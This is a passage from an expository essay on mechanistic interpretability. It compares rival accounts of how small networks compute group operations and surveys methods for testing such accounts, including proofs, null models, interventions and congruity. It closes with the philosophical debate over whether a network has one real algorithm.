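Both teams concentrated on the 120 arrangements of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues found that the network's embeddings, its internal codes for the inputs, consisted almost entirely of entries from two irreducible representations. Two matching patterns explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. In the hidden layer, the product's matrix accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the main group of neurons, but deleting it raised the loss, the error that training minimises, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is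 worse than random guessing. Deleting the parts that depended on just one input made no difference.

These deletions show that the network needs information about the product, but they do not show how it computes the product. Chughtai and colleagues did not work out in detail how ReLU would multiply the matrices. They also could not explain why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size.

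Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional representation that records whether an arrangement is odd or even. In nearly all neurons, each input's contribution was almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup. When they removed the neurons without this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. The output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81%, while the correlation was about zero for neurons tied to different subgroups of the same type. The matrix account doesn't predict this difference, because such neurons often use the same representation.

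Stander and colleagues then intervened on the networks. If a neuron detects a coset when its two inputs cancel, reversing the sign of one input should ruin the result, but reversing both should not. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a neuron would then respond whenever its inputs fail to cancel, not only when their sum is positive. All three predictions held, and they argued that the matrix account did not predict the improvement from using the absolute value.

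Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53 (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and {0}, so the networks can't be using the coset algorithm.

| Intervention | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
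| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects go in the same direction in both columns. Taking the absolute value also reduced the loss in both, so even the result that had seemed to support the coset account can occur without cosets. The interventions could have refuted that account, but their success gave it little support because networks using a different algorithm pass them too. McCracken and colleagues would reply that addition modulo 53 still has approximate cosets. That may be enough to defend a broader version of the account, but not the exact version the interventions were meant to confirm.

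### A combined account, tested by proof

Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that connects the two explanations. With three objects, the relevant matrices are the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, which move its corners onto one another. The distance of a chosen corner along a fixed line then has three possible values, one for each place the corner can land. This distance is therefore constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, and it is also a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they come from a set of vectors that the matrices move onto one another, like the triangle's corners. They call this a ρ-set.

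In their account, each neuron compares where one input sends a vector with where the other input sends it, and lowers the scores of answers that the comparison rules out. This is close to the coset algorithm, but it specifies the numbers neurons assign to cosets and how neurons work together. It also explains the puzzling preference for one of the two four-dimensional representations. The preferred one needs only five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

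To test the account, they used it to prove lower bounds on accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its score for the correct answer exceeds every other score.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the possible difference in step 3. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

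A false explanation can't inflate the result, because the difference between the two networks counts against it. The proof must also be faster than testing every input, since that requires no explanation. Here the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five objects, with an average accuracy of 100%. The coset explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. The ρ-set explanation gave an average bound of 50.4%, with bounds close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Inspection showed that 45 networks did not match the ρ-set explanation, for example because they lacked some of the neurons it required. For the other 55, the bound averaged 91.7%.

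The high bounds are much better evidence than the earlier interventions, because they require the explanation to account for nearly everything in the weights that affects the answer. The zeros are harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for everything the coset explanation left unspecified in order to turn it into a proof, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A high bound also doesn't show that an explanation is unique, since a different description of the same weights might lead to an equally good proof.

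More recent work asks why training leads to these structures. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes what a network has learned at each stage in terms of irreducible representations, with modular addition as a special case. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis of modular addition to arbitrary finite groups. Both papers' results support Chughtai and colleagues' account of what networks represent, but not the claim that networks multiply matrices, because neurons that compare cosets can use the same representations.

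### What decided the disputes

Swapping activations between inputs settled neither dispute. Stander and colleagues took their method partly from work on causal abstraction, but they changed signs, added noise and altered the ReLU function instead of replacing a neuron's value with its value from another input. Such a swap could have tested whether a neuron carries a particular coset, but it would not have distinguished the accounts on its own, because the matrices contain the same information.

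A closer look at the hidden layer and a more general description of the algorithm changed the debate about modular addition. The evidence now favours the view that this layer averages rather than multiplies, even in networks once classed as clocks. Researchers haven't agreed on how much of the later computation has to match for clocks and pizzas to count as one algorithm.

In the dispute over groups, the combined account came from analysis of the weights and was then tested by proof. All 100 networks had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, so neither pattern could be used to identify the networks that the combined account failed to describe. Wu and colleagues found those networks only when they tried and failed to prove that they were accurate.

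## Further tests that narrow the candidates

The proofs about group multiplication were possible because the networks were small enough to read weight by weight. For larger networks, researchers need other ways to rule out an algorithm that has passed the swap test. The easiest is to repeat the same search on a network that can't contain the algorithm.

### Searching where there is nothing to find

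In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis for brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis falsely detected such activity because it tested many points in the brain without allowing for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar false findings about neural networks and recommends checking every explanation against a null model, a system in which any success must come from the method or the input.

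There are several ways to build one, and they exclude different rival accounts of a high score:

- Giving the whole network random weights tests whether the search would succeed on any network of the same design.
- Randomising the later layers, but keeping the trained codes for the input tokens, tests whether the information was already in those codes.
- Shuffling the labels tests whether the method is flexible enough to fit an arbitrary pattern.

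The researcher repeats the full analysis on B null models and calculates

```
p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)
```

A small p means the null models rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the customary 0.05 threshold.

The paper applies this test to probes, using 100 null models each time. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing in every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on randomised copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised copies only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model. The token codes alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final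 layers did clearly better than the random ones.

The same calculation works for interchange interventions. The flexible alignment maps succeeded even on untrained Pythia models, so p would be 1 with them however well the trained model scored. Linear maps would be much more likely to pass.

For swaps, the equivalent of shuffled labels is an algorithm that researchers have no reason to expect the network to follow. In the logic puzzle, a researcher who has found a site for p could use the same kind of map to look for the variable in algorithm C, which records whether an odd number of facts are true. If that search also succeeds, finding p is weak evidence. If it fails, the result for p is more convincing, but B remains a serious rival, because a network that computes B differs from a random one just as much as a network that computes A does.

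### Explanations as statistical estimates

*Dead Salmons* also proposes, more broadly, that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate from data. The researcher first states which questions the explanation must answer and how much each counts, which explanations are allowed, and how to score errors. The best explanation has the lowest average error, and the problem is identifiable if only one explanation achieves that error. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them.

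IIA fits this scheme. The questions are swaps, the admissible explanations are the possible alignments between the algorithm and the network, and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, so IIA is 1 minus the average error. Researchers usually report IIA without a margin of error, even though they test only a sample of swaps and the search for an alignment involves chance. Dalton's eight successes in 64 swaps, for example, are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 23%, even if we ignore the variation between searches.

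A tiny network in the paper's appendix shows how the choice of test affects which circuits pass. The network copies its input x, which is 0 or 1, into two units, m1 and m2, and outputs m1 OR m2. If a circuit only has to reproduce the normal output when the units outside it are set to 0, then m1 alone, m2 alone, and both together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between m1 and m2, which no general preference can break because the two units play identical roles.

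We can distinguish the tied explanations by forcing one unit at a time. If x is 0 and we force m1 to 1, the network returns 1, but an explanation that contains only m2 predicts 0. Forcing m2 likewise rules out the explanation that contains only m1, which leaves only the explanation that contains both.

More generally, if at least one admissible explanation is exactly right, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, and admitting more explanations can only enlarge it. This is why joint swaps can rule out rivals that single swaps don't, and why flexible alignment maps bring rivals back. The scheme doesn't specify which questions to ask or which explanations to admit. Someone who admits only A and B may get a unique answer, but has assumed that every other algorithm is wrong.

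### Predicting mistakes on new inputs

A network that gets its right answers by computing a certain variable should tend to make mistakes when it fails to compute that variable. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tested whether this helps predict mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took their candidate algorithms from earlier research.

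Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, reuses the swap test. For the task of choosing between Mary and John, it works like this:

1. Use DAS on ordinary sentences to find a site for the variable that records whether the first or the second name is the answer.
2. Take an unfamiliar sentence, for example one with names from another language, as the source. Swap its value at the site into several ordinary sentences.
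3. Count how often the model then gives the name that the algorithm predicts. If it usually does, predict that the model will answer the unfamiliar sentence correctly.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its own answer, and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They tested five tasks with two kinds of change each, and the table shows one change per task. The scores are the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50.

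| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mary and John, names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts about cities, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
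| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods' average. Its advantage was clearest on the price-range task. On familiar prompts, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91, but when the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.63 while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.86. The probe presumably relied on features that accompany correct answers on familiar prompts but don't produce them.

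This evidence can separate sites that the swap test can't. Sites with higher IIA generally gave better forecasts, but this pattern didn't hold when IIA was close to 100%. Some sites in early layers had high IIA but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. When two sites have similar IIA, they recommend choosing the one that gives better forecasts.

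Forecasts are less useful for choosing between algorithms. The study did not compare rival algorithms for the same task, so its results support the variables it tested without excluding others. A and B would also be hard to separate this way because they agree on every input, so if the network misreads o1, both lead to the same wrong answer. Their forecasts differ only for mistakes further inside the network, such as a wrong value for q when r is right. A researcher would need enough of these mistakes to see which algorithm accounts for them.

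### Comparing networks that use known algorithms

To test their method for deciding whether two networks share an algorithm, Sun and Toneva needed a case where the answer is certain. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, …, 10 or its reverse. The other two look for duplicates by counting, which is enough because a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 without duplicates must contain all ten.

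The six programs were written in RASP, a language whose programs can be turned into transformers. Each program was used to generate 100 transformers with different designs and weights, using a technique that constrains the networks to keep the same algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

The method rests on a simple idea, which Sun and Toneva explain in their conference slides: if two models use the same algorithm, suitable changes to one should make it look like the other. To compare two models, they repeat these steps:

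1. Make two variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task, so that the algorithm should stay the same.
2. Measure how similar the variants' activations are, by checking how accurately a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's.
3. Check whether a variant of the first model is closer to its sibling or to a variant of the second model. Then do the same starting from the second model.

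If the algorithms are the same, siblings should have no advantage, and they should be closer in about half of the comparisons. The score, called congruity, is

```
congruity = 1 − | s/n − 1 |
```

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of times, out of 2n comparisons, that the sibling was closer. It is 1 if siblings win half the time and 0 if they always win.

Congruity was high between networks built from the same program and low between networks built from different ones. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs. The method therefore detected both the exact program and the broader family. Agreement between different sorting programs may be well below 0.43, because that average appears to include each program's comparison with itself. If those four comparisons scored close to 1, the other twelve averaged about 0.24.

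Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of choosing between Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that the small and medium GPT-2 models use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Average congruity within the two families was 0.73 and 0.92, but only 0.13 between them. However, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters was unusually similar to the medium GPT-2, and the one with 410 million to the small GPT-2. Sun and Toneva don't have a firm explanation for this.

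These results match the earlier studies, but they are weaker evidence than the experiment with the six hand-written programs, where the networks built from each program had many different designs. Pythia models share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed.

A third experiment compared tasks rather than models. In GPT-2, congruity between identifying parts of speech and predicting the next token averaged 0.48. It was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or the punctuation at the end of a sentence, but not when it was an article or a preposition. This could mean that GPT-2 predicts some punctuation by grammatical processing, but nobody knows whether it does, so the experiment can't show whether the method works.

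The method assumes that researchers know a model's circuit well enough to alter everything else without changing the algorithm. This is a substantial assumption for GPT-2. The circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the Mary and John task barely overlap, so parts outside one circuit may well belong to another.

It also assumes that linear similarity between activations reflects similarity between algorithms. Sun and Toneva prove that the two are related, provided that each layer's activations are approximately a linear function of the output and the output is approximately a linear function of them. In simplified notation, their bounds are

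```
(D_act − e) / (L + 1)   ≤   D_alg   ≤   D_act + e + v + 2w
```

D_act is the error of the best linear maps between the two models' activations, and D_alg is the distance between the sets of networks that implement the two algorithms. The term e grows if the models' outputs differ or the linear assumption fails. If a network stores its variables non-linearly, e may be large, which weakens both bounds. The term v measures how much the implementations of each algorithm vary. A very general description of an algorithm has many implementations, so v is large and the upper bound is loose. L is large if small changes to the circuit can greatly change the activations, and w measures how much information about the circuit is missing from the activations.

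Congruity could still help distinguish A from B. A researcher could build many networks that compute A and many that compute B, then check which group the trained GPT-2 more closely resembles. The networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to follow the factored or expanded algorithm would be a good first test, since those algorithms are about as similar to each other as A and B are.

### Testing the tests

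*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, from July 2026, also starts from known explanations, but uses them to evaluate the measures of success. Its benchmark contains ten simulated systems, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a gene network, a 1970s microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a sorting program. For each system, the researchers wrote an accepted high-level explanation and several deliberately broken versions. They checked whether each of more than thirty measures could tell the valid explanations from the broken ones.

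Measures based on matching outputs, statistical information or sensitivity to inputs were not reliable. The measures that used interventions did best, but they differed from one another. The researchers designed six small failures that were hard to detect without the right intervention, and IIA detected only two.

They propose an alternative called the causal abstraction error, which can force several variables at once and checks intermediate variables as well as the output. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, since leaving out a part implies that changing it should make no difference. This measure detected all six failures, but missed two when the disturbances were omitted. In the earlier three-unit network, disturbing the unit that B leaves out would refute B, much as causal scrubbing did.

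The number of interventions needed to rule out a false explanation depends mostly on how rarely it makes a wrong prediction. For most benchmark systems, about 30 were enough. In the compiled transformers, a false explanation failed only when the first number in the list was the smallest, so the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. The size of the network made little difference. In the three-unit network, B fails on 20 of the 512 joint swaps, so a researcher would need to sample about 76 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

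The causal abstraction error is harder to apply to a trained language model than IIA. It requires a map that can translate the activations at each site into a value of the variable, and any value back into activations, whereas a swap only copies activations from another input. Disturbing the parts of the network that the algorithm leaves out can also push the network into unnatural states, and in one of the six tests it made valid explanations look worse. A short algorithm leaves out nearly everything in a language model, including the parts that produce grammatical text, so large disturbances would probably change the output even if the algorithm were right.

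### Learning the algorithm from the activations

All the tests so far require someone to propose candidate algorithms, and the right one may not be among them. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, June 2026) gives conditions under which a program can find the high-level variables itself.

Their main assumption is that neurons influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Each factor summarises some neurons and helps determine others. A table of which neurons affect which is therefore built from a few repeated patterns, one per factor. A second assumption is that every factor has anchors: at least one neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one that depends only on that factor. An anchor's row or column in the table contains only its factor's pattern, which makes it possible to separate the factors.

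Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors form a causal abstraction of the neurons. With anchors, the table determines the connections between neurons and factors, except for the order of the factors. Learning the table from data requires further assumptions, for example that no unrecorded cause affects several neurons. The table does not fully determine a factor's values, because any reversible recoding of them would have the same effects. If each factor is a weighted sum of its neurons, only the scale and zero point remain undetermined, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

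On artificial data that met the assumptions, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when at least one of the two kinds of connection was linear, and 0.63 when neither was. The only trained networks in the study had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and decided whether numbers up to a million were divisible by 6. One might expect such a network to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. One learned factor had a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, but the evidence for divisibility by 3 was much weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1 that also captures non-linear relationships, divisibility by 3 scored 0.32, while irrelevant facts such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14.

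The low figure could mean that the method missed the check for divisibility by 3, or that the networks use a shortcut that works only up to a million. Intervening on the learned factors, which the researchers list as future work, could help decide between these explanations. They have not applied the method to a language model. To do so, they would need to know the number of factors in advance, and they would need anchors, which may not exist where every layer can read from nearly everything before it. The uniqueness result compares only explanations with the assumed structure, so it excludes A or B only if the network has that structure.

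### Intervening until the survivors agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated three mechanisms by choosing swaps for which the mechanisms would produce different answers. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turned this strategy into a general procedure with a guarantee. The procedure starts with every candidate that fits the observations. It finds the lowest-cost intervention on which two candidates disagree, performs it on the real system, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost.

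If the true description was among the candidates at the start, every remaining candidate now predicts the system correctly on all those interventions, including untried ones. Several candidates may remain, and they may disagree about more demanding interventions. Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that observation alone can't provide such a guarantee, however much data there is. Any method that only observes has an expected error of at least half the largest disagreement between the candidates on some system consistent with the data.

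The researchers tested the procedure on networks that take images of three handwritten digits as input. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the left one of the other two digits, and otherwise it selects the right one. The correct answer is "yes" if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the images available for observation, high digits were reddish and low ones greenish, so a network could answer correctly using either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers recoloured or replaced a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26% of the time, because the networks had learned to use colour.

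For 18 specially designed networks, the researchers knew which unit held the network's judgement of each digit, but not how that judgement depended on shape and colour. They needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to determine this to within 0.05 in output probability. Whenever the true description was among the candidates, the guarantee held for every permitted intervention, in all 1,728 runs.

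Three of the 18 networks ignored the unit for the pointer and used a separate pathway to choose between left and right, which no candidate allowed for. When the researchers permitted interventions on that unit, up to 97% of the runs ended with a false guarantee. The candidates all agreed about the unit's effect, so the procedure never tested it. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these false guarantees, so random checks are useful even after a procedure has eliminated every disagreement among the candidates. By the paper's formula, about 60 random interventions would give a 95% chance of catching a set of candidates that is wrong on 5% of interventions.

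The guarantee doesn't yet extend to trained language models. The procedure needs a finite list of interventions, and the candidates must be simple enough for a program to search all of them exactly. It also relied on networks with one unit for each judgement. In a language model, a researcher would first have to learn an alignment map, and the guarantee would depend on that map being right.

### When two alignments are the same

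Different searches may find different alignments for the same algorithm, and alignments that differ only in notation shouldn't count as rivals. In October 2026, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* gave a precise condition for when two alignments differ only in notation, provided that each variable has its own block of coordinates and researchers always intervene on a whole block. Researchers can rewrite the coordinates within each block in any reversible way, and then reorder the coordinates, without changing what any intervention means. The paper proves that these are the only changes guaranteed to preserve every causal abstraction built on the blocks.

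Mixing two blocks can break the relation even if no information is lost. Suppose one coordinate holds x1 and another holds x2, each 0 or 1, and we replace the first with x1 XOR x2. Forcing x1 to 0 then means copying the second coordinate into the first, rather than setting a coordinate to a fixed value.

Algorithm C passed the swap test using this kind of mixture. Its alignment map replaced o3 with a coordinate that depended on all three facts, so the theorem doesn't support treating C's alignment as the original one in different notation.

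However, a change that mixes blocks doesn't always break the abstraction under study. Suppose an algorithm's first variable is x1 XOR x2 and its second is x3 XOR x4. If we replace x1 with x1 XOR x3 and x2 with x2 XOR x3, the two x3 terms cancel, and the first variable is still the XOR of the first two coordinates. The theorem guarantees only that a change outside the permitted class breaks at least one possible abstraction, which might not be the one under study.

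The result assumes an exact and correct abstraction. The accompanying experiment used small networks trained to compress artificial data. The researchers found how to change one concept in a reference network, then translated the edit for four others, all of which produced nearly the intended output. They excluded another six networks because these had reconstructed the data too poorly. For a trained language model, the theorem could help remove duplicates from a list of alignments, but only to the extent that its conditions hold approximately, and nobody has yet tested this.

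## Whether a network has one real algorithm

Several candidate algorithms may pass every available test. This matters only if one of them is the network's real algorithm, and it isn't obvious what "real" means. The real algorithm could be the one whose steps match separate physical parts of the system, the one that fits at a chosen level of detail, the one that lets people control the network, or the one that predicts its behaviour in new situations. Philosophers debated a version of this question decades ago, when they asked what makes it true that a brain or a computer carries out a particular computation.

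### Rocks, clocks and dials

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers reconstructs the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, "on" and "off". Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states during seven successive minutes, s1 to s7, are all different. If we count s1, s3, s5 and s7 as "on" and the others as "off", the rock alternates between "on" and "off" as the automaton does. In 1992, the philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar.

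Chalmers objects that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do. He says a real implementation would also do the right thing if conditions were slightly different, and would have physical counterparts for states that didn't come up. These requirements are still too weak, because any object with a clock (a part that reliably passes through a long series of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it) would count as implementing every automaton that takes no input. Each dial setting provides a new series of states to label, so every state of the automaton can have a counterpart with the right successor.

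A similar trick works for automata with inputs. Suppose one machine returns 0 for every number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then returns 0 either way. Suppose the first machine also has a dial and a memory that records every input. Each history of inputs leaves the memory in a different state, which we can label with the state the prime-tester would be in after the same inputs. The labels change correctly for every possible input, so the first machine counts as testing for primes, although it does no arithmetic.

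Chalmers's solution is to describe a computation's state as a list of values. Each value must have its own region of the physical system, and the regions must interact as the rules require in every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. A system could get around these requirements only if every region recorded the previous contents of all the regions. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. No realistic system could do this. Chalmers would like to exclude such systems even in principle, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he leaves the details open.

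### Triviality in neural networks

In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to restate the demand for matching causal structure. They hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. A translation is a reversible redescription of the system's variables, such as a rotation. They allow translation because trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons.

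Translation also weakens Chalmers's requirement of separate regions. He warned that if each value in the list can be an arbitrary function of the whole system, the system no longer needs independent parts, and the list adds nothing to a single undivided state. Even a rotation lets each variable depend on every neuron in a layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted invertible maps, any algorithm for a task passes the swap test on almost any network that solves the task.

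Geiger and colleagues read this theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, because it meets the causal requirements that philosophers had added to block them. The theorem doesn't apply to rocks, because the network has to give the right answers, but a network that does so needs almost nothing else to count as implementing the algorithm. Like the trick with the prime-tester, the proof takes an internal state that identifies the whole input and gives it whatever label the algorithm calls for. Chalmers's point about size doesn't help here, because the theorem treats activations as real numbers, and a single real number can in principle hold any amount of information.

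### Two circuits for the same task

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two circuits for the hierarchical equality task. The inputs a1 to a4 are each 0 or 1, and an answer of 1 means "true". They call the circuits M and M*:

```
M:    b1 = (a1 = a2)     b2 = (a3 = a4)                  answer = (b1 = b2)
M*:   d1 = (a1 = a2)     d2 = ((a1 = a2) = (a3 = a4))    answer = d2
```

M computes both equalities and compares them. M* computes the first equality and separately computes the final answer in a single step. In M*, d1 has no effect.

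| First pair matches | Second pair matches | b1, b2 in M | d1, d2 in M* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| no | no | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

In each circuit, every row has a different pair of values, so one can convert either circuit's pair into the other's. To get from M* to M, one sets b1 to d1, and b2 to 1 if d1 and d2 are equal and to 0 otherwise. M is therefore a translation of M*.

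Interventions are harder to convert. Forcing b1 to 1 in M makes the answer depend only on whether the second pair matches, but forcing d1 to 1 in M* changes nothing. To get the same effect in M*, one has to hold d1 at 1 and also replace the rule for d2 with one that compares only a3 and a4. Geiger and colleagues allow such replacements because they combine the same way ordinary interventions do. For example, one can replace the rules that correspond to b1 and those that correspond to b2 in either order.

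Suppose a network has two hidden units that hold d1 and d2, and its output copies d2. The 16 inputs give 256 base-source pairs. If a researcher takes d1 as the site for b1, the swaps match M's predictions on only 128 pairs, because swapping d1 never changes the output. With the translation above, all 256 match. No rotation of the two units can match all 256, because after a rotation, a given change in the source value moves d2 by the same amount for every base. But M predicts that changing b1 from 0 to 1 raises the answer when b2 is 1 and lowers it when b2 is 0.

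Whether M and M* are one algorithm or two therefore depends on the standard. By Buller's standard they are strongly equivalent, unlike A and B from the logic puzzle, because their intermediate states correspond one to one. If the maps have to be linear, they are two algorithms. They also differ for an engineer who wants the network to ignore the first pair. In M, the engineer only has to hold b1 at 1. In M*, the engineer could check whether d1 and d2 are equal and write the result into d2. This would give the right output, but the engineer's program would have worked out whether the second pair matches, which no step of M* does separately.

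Geiger and colleagues consider whether M* nevertheless represents the first equality. They use three conditions: the representation carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the representation can be wrong. The variable d1 meets the first condition but not the second. They argue that M* can meet all three, but only if the representation is the whole operation of replacing rules, not a state of the circuit. This is very different from the usual idea of a representation as a site that stores a variable.

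### The case for a single true explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a trained network contains one explanation of its behaviour for researchers to discover. The paper calls this the "ur-explanation", an idealised account of how the network gets from input to output using the structures it learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

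Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument comes from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. By the same reasoning, a network that does well on new data must have learned some of the real structure behind the data. Likewise, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer, and interventions confirm that these activations act as representations, then the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

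The first step gives good reason to believe that successful networks contain structure, but not that a single algorithm describes that structure. A network that computes A and one that computes B would be equally successful, so we can't infer from success alone which algorithm a network uses. The second step has a similar weakness, because M and its translation together predict both hidden units of an M* network perfectly on every input. An explanation can also succeed for reasons that are neither miraculous nor evidence of its truth, as when flexible alignment maps fitted an algorithm to untrained Pythia models.

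Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on that person's purpose and the precision they need. There could still be a single target that people describe more or less accurately. But the most accurate description is a complete record of the network's calculations, which they rightly say is too long to be illuminating. Choosing the ur-explanation therefore requires a criterion besides accuracy, and rival algorithms could meet that criterion equally well.

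Someone who believes in a single real algorithm can reply that better constraints on the maps will decide between algorithms that fit equally well. The best evidence for this is that Sutter and colleagues, using linear maps, identified the right algorithm in networks they had trained to follow a known one, although that training favoured linear maps. Chalmers's idea of a uniform mechanism might exclude lookup tables, but it probably wouldn't exclude the translation from M* to M, because that translation is one short rule.

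It's also possible that no general criterion exists. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats physical realisation as a primitive concept, which we can clarify without defining it by necessary and sufficient conditions. The paper points out that concepts such as cause and knowledge have also resisted reduction. If realisation is primitive, the lack of a definition isn't evidence that networks lack real algorithms, but researchers still need a way to choose between A and B.

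### Levels of description

Sun and Toneva argue that "the same algorithm" has a useful meaning only after someone has chosen a level of description, by which they mean a set of variables. If matching at any one level were enough, any two networks with the same outputs would share an algorithm, because both match a model that has only an input and an output. There would then be no difference between computing the same function and using the same algorithm.

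They prove two further results that point the same way. First, any two circuits with the same outputs can be run side by side in one network that averages their answers. Both circuits are then abstractions of this network, but only because the proof limits interventions to the input and the output. If a researcher changed p in the half that computes A, the average could be 0.5, an answer that A never gives. Second, if two circuits each have a variable that affects nothing, a reversible translation turns one into the other. The idle variable can store the values of all the variables in the other circuit, much as the memory did in the machine that always returns 0.

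Sun and Toneva therefore have good reason to insist on choosing a level, but that choice doesn't settle every dispute. M and M* both have two true-or-false variables between input and answer. A and B both build the answer from a few true-or-false steps, but their steps differ. Even at a fixed level, the result depends on which alignment maps the researcher allows, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge.

### Harmless differences and real conflicts

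Having several explanations isn't always a problem. Méloux and colleagues note that explanations in science often coexist because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Chalmers points out that one computer can run several programs, and that a brain presumably implements many automata, depending on which part one examines and how closely, but he holds that each description is still objectively right or wrong. *Computation, implementation, cognition* (Shagrir, 2012) argues that theories designed to avoid the conclusion that every system implements every automaton still allow one system to implement several at once.

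Two accounts of a network conflict if they predict different effects for some possible intervention on it. This test can be applied only if each account specifies where its variables are in the network and how their values correspond to the network's states. Otherwise, the account doesn't predict what any physical change will do.

| Accounts of one network | Conflict? |
|---|---|
| One site counts how many of o1 and o2 are true; the same site holds p | No: p treats counts of 0 and 1 alike |
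| The network compares both pairs; it compares the left pair | No: the second account leaves out a step |
| A describes an early layer; B describes the next layer | No: both can be true |
| M, using the translation; M*, at the same two units | No: they agree on every setting of d1 and d2 |
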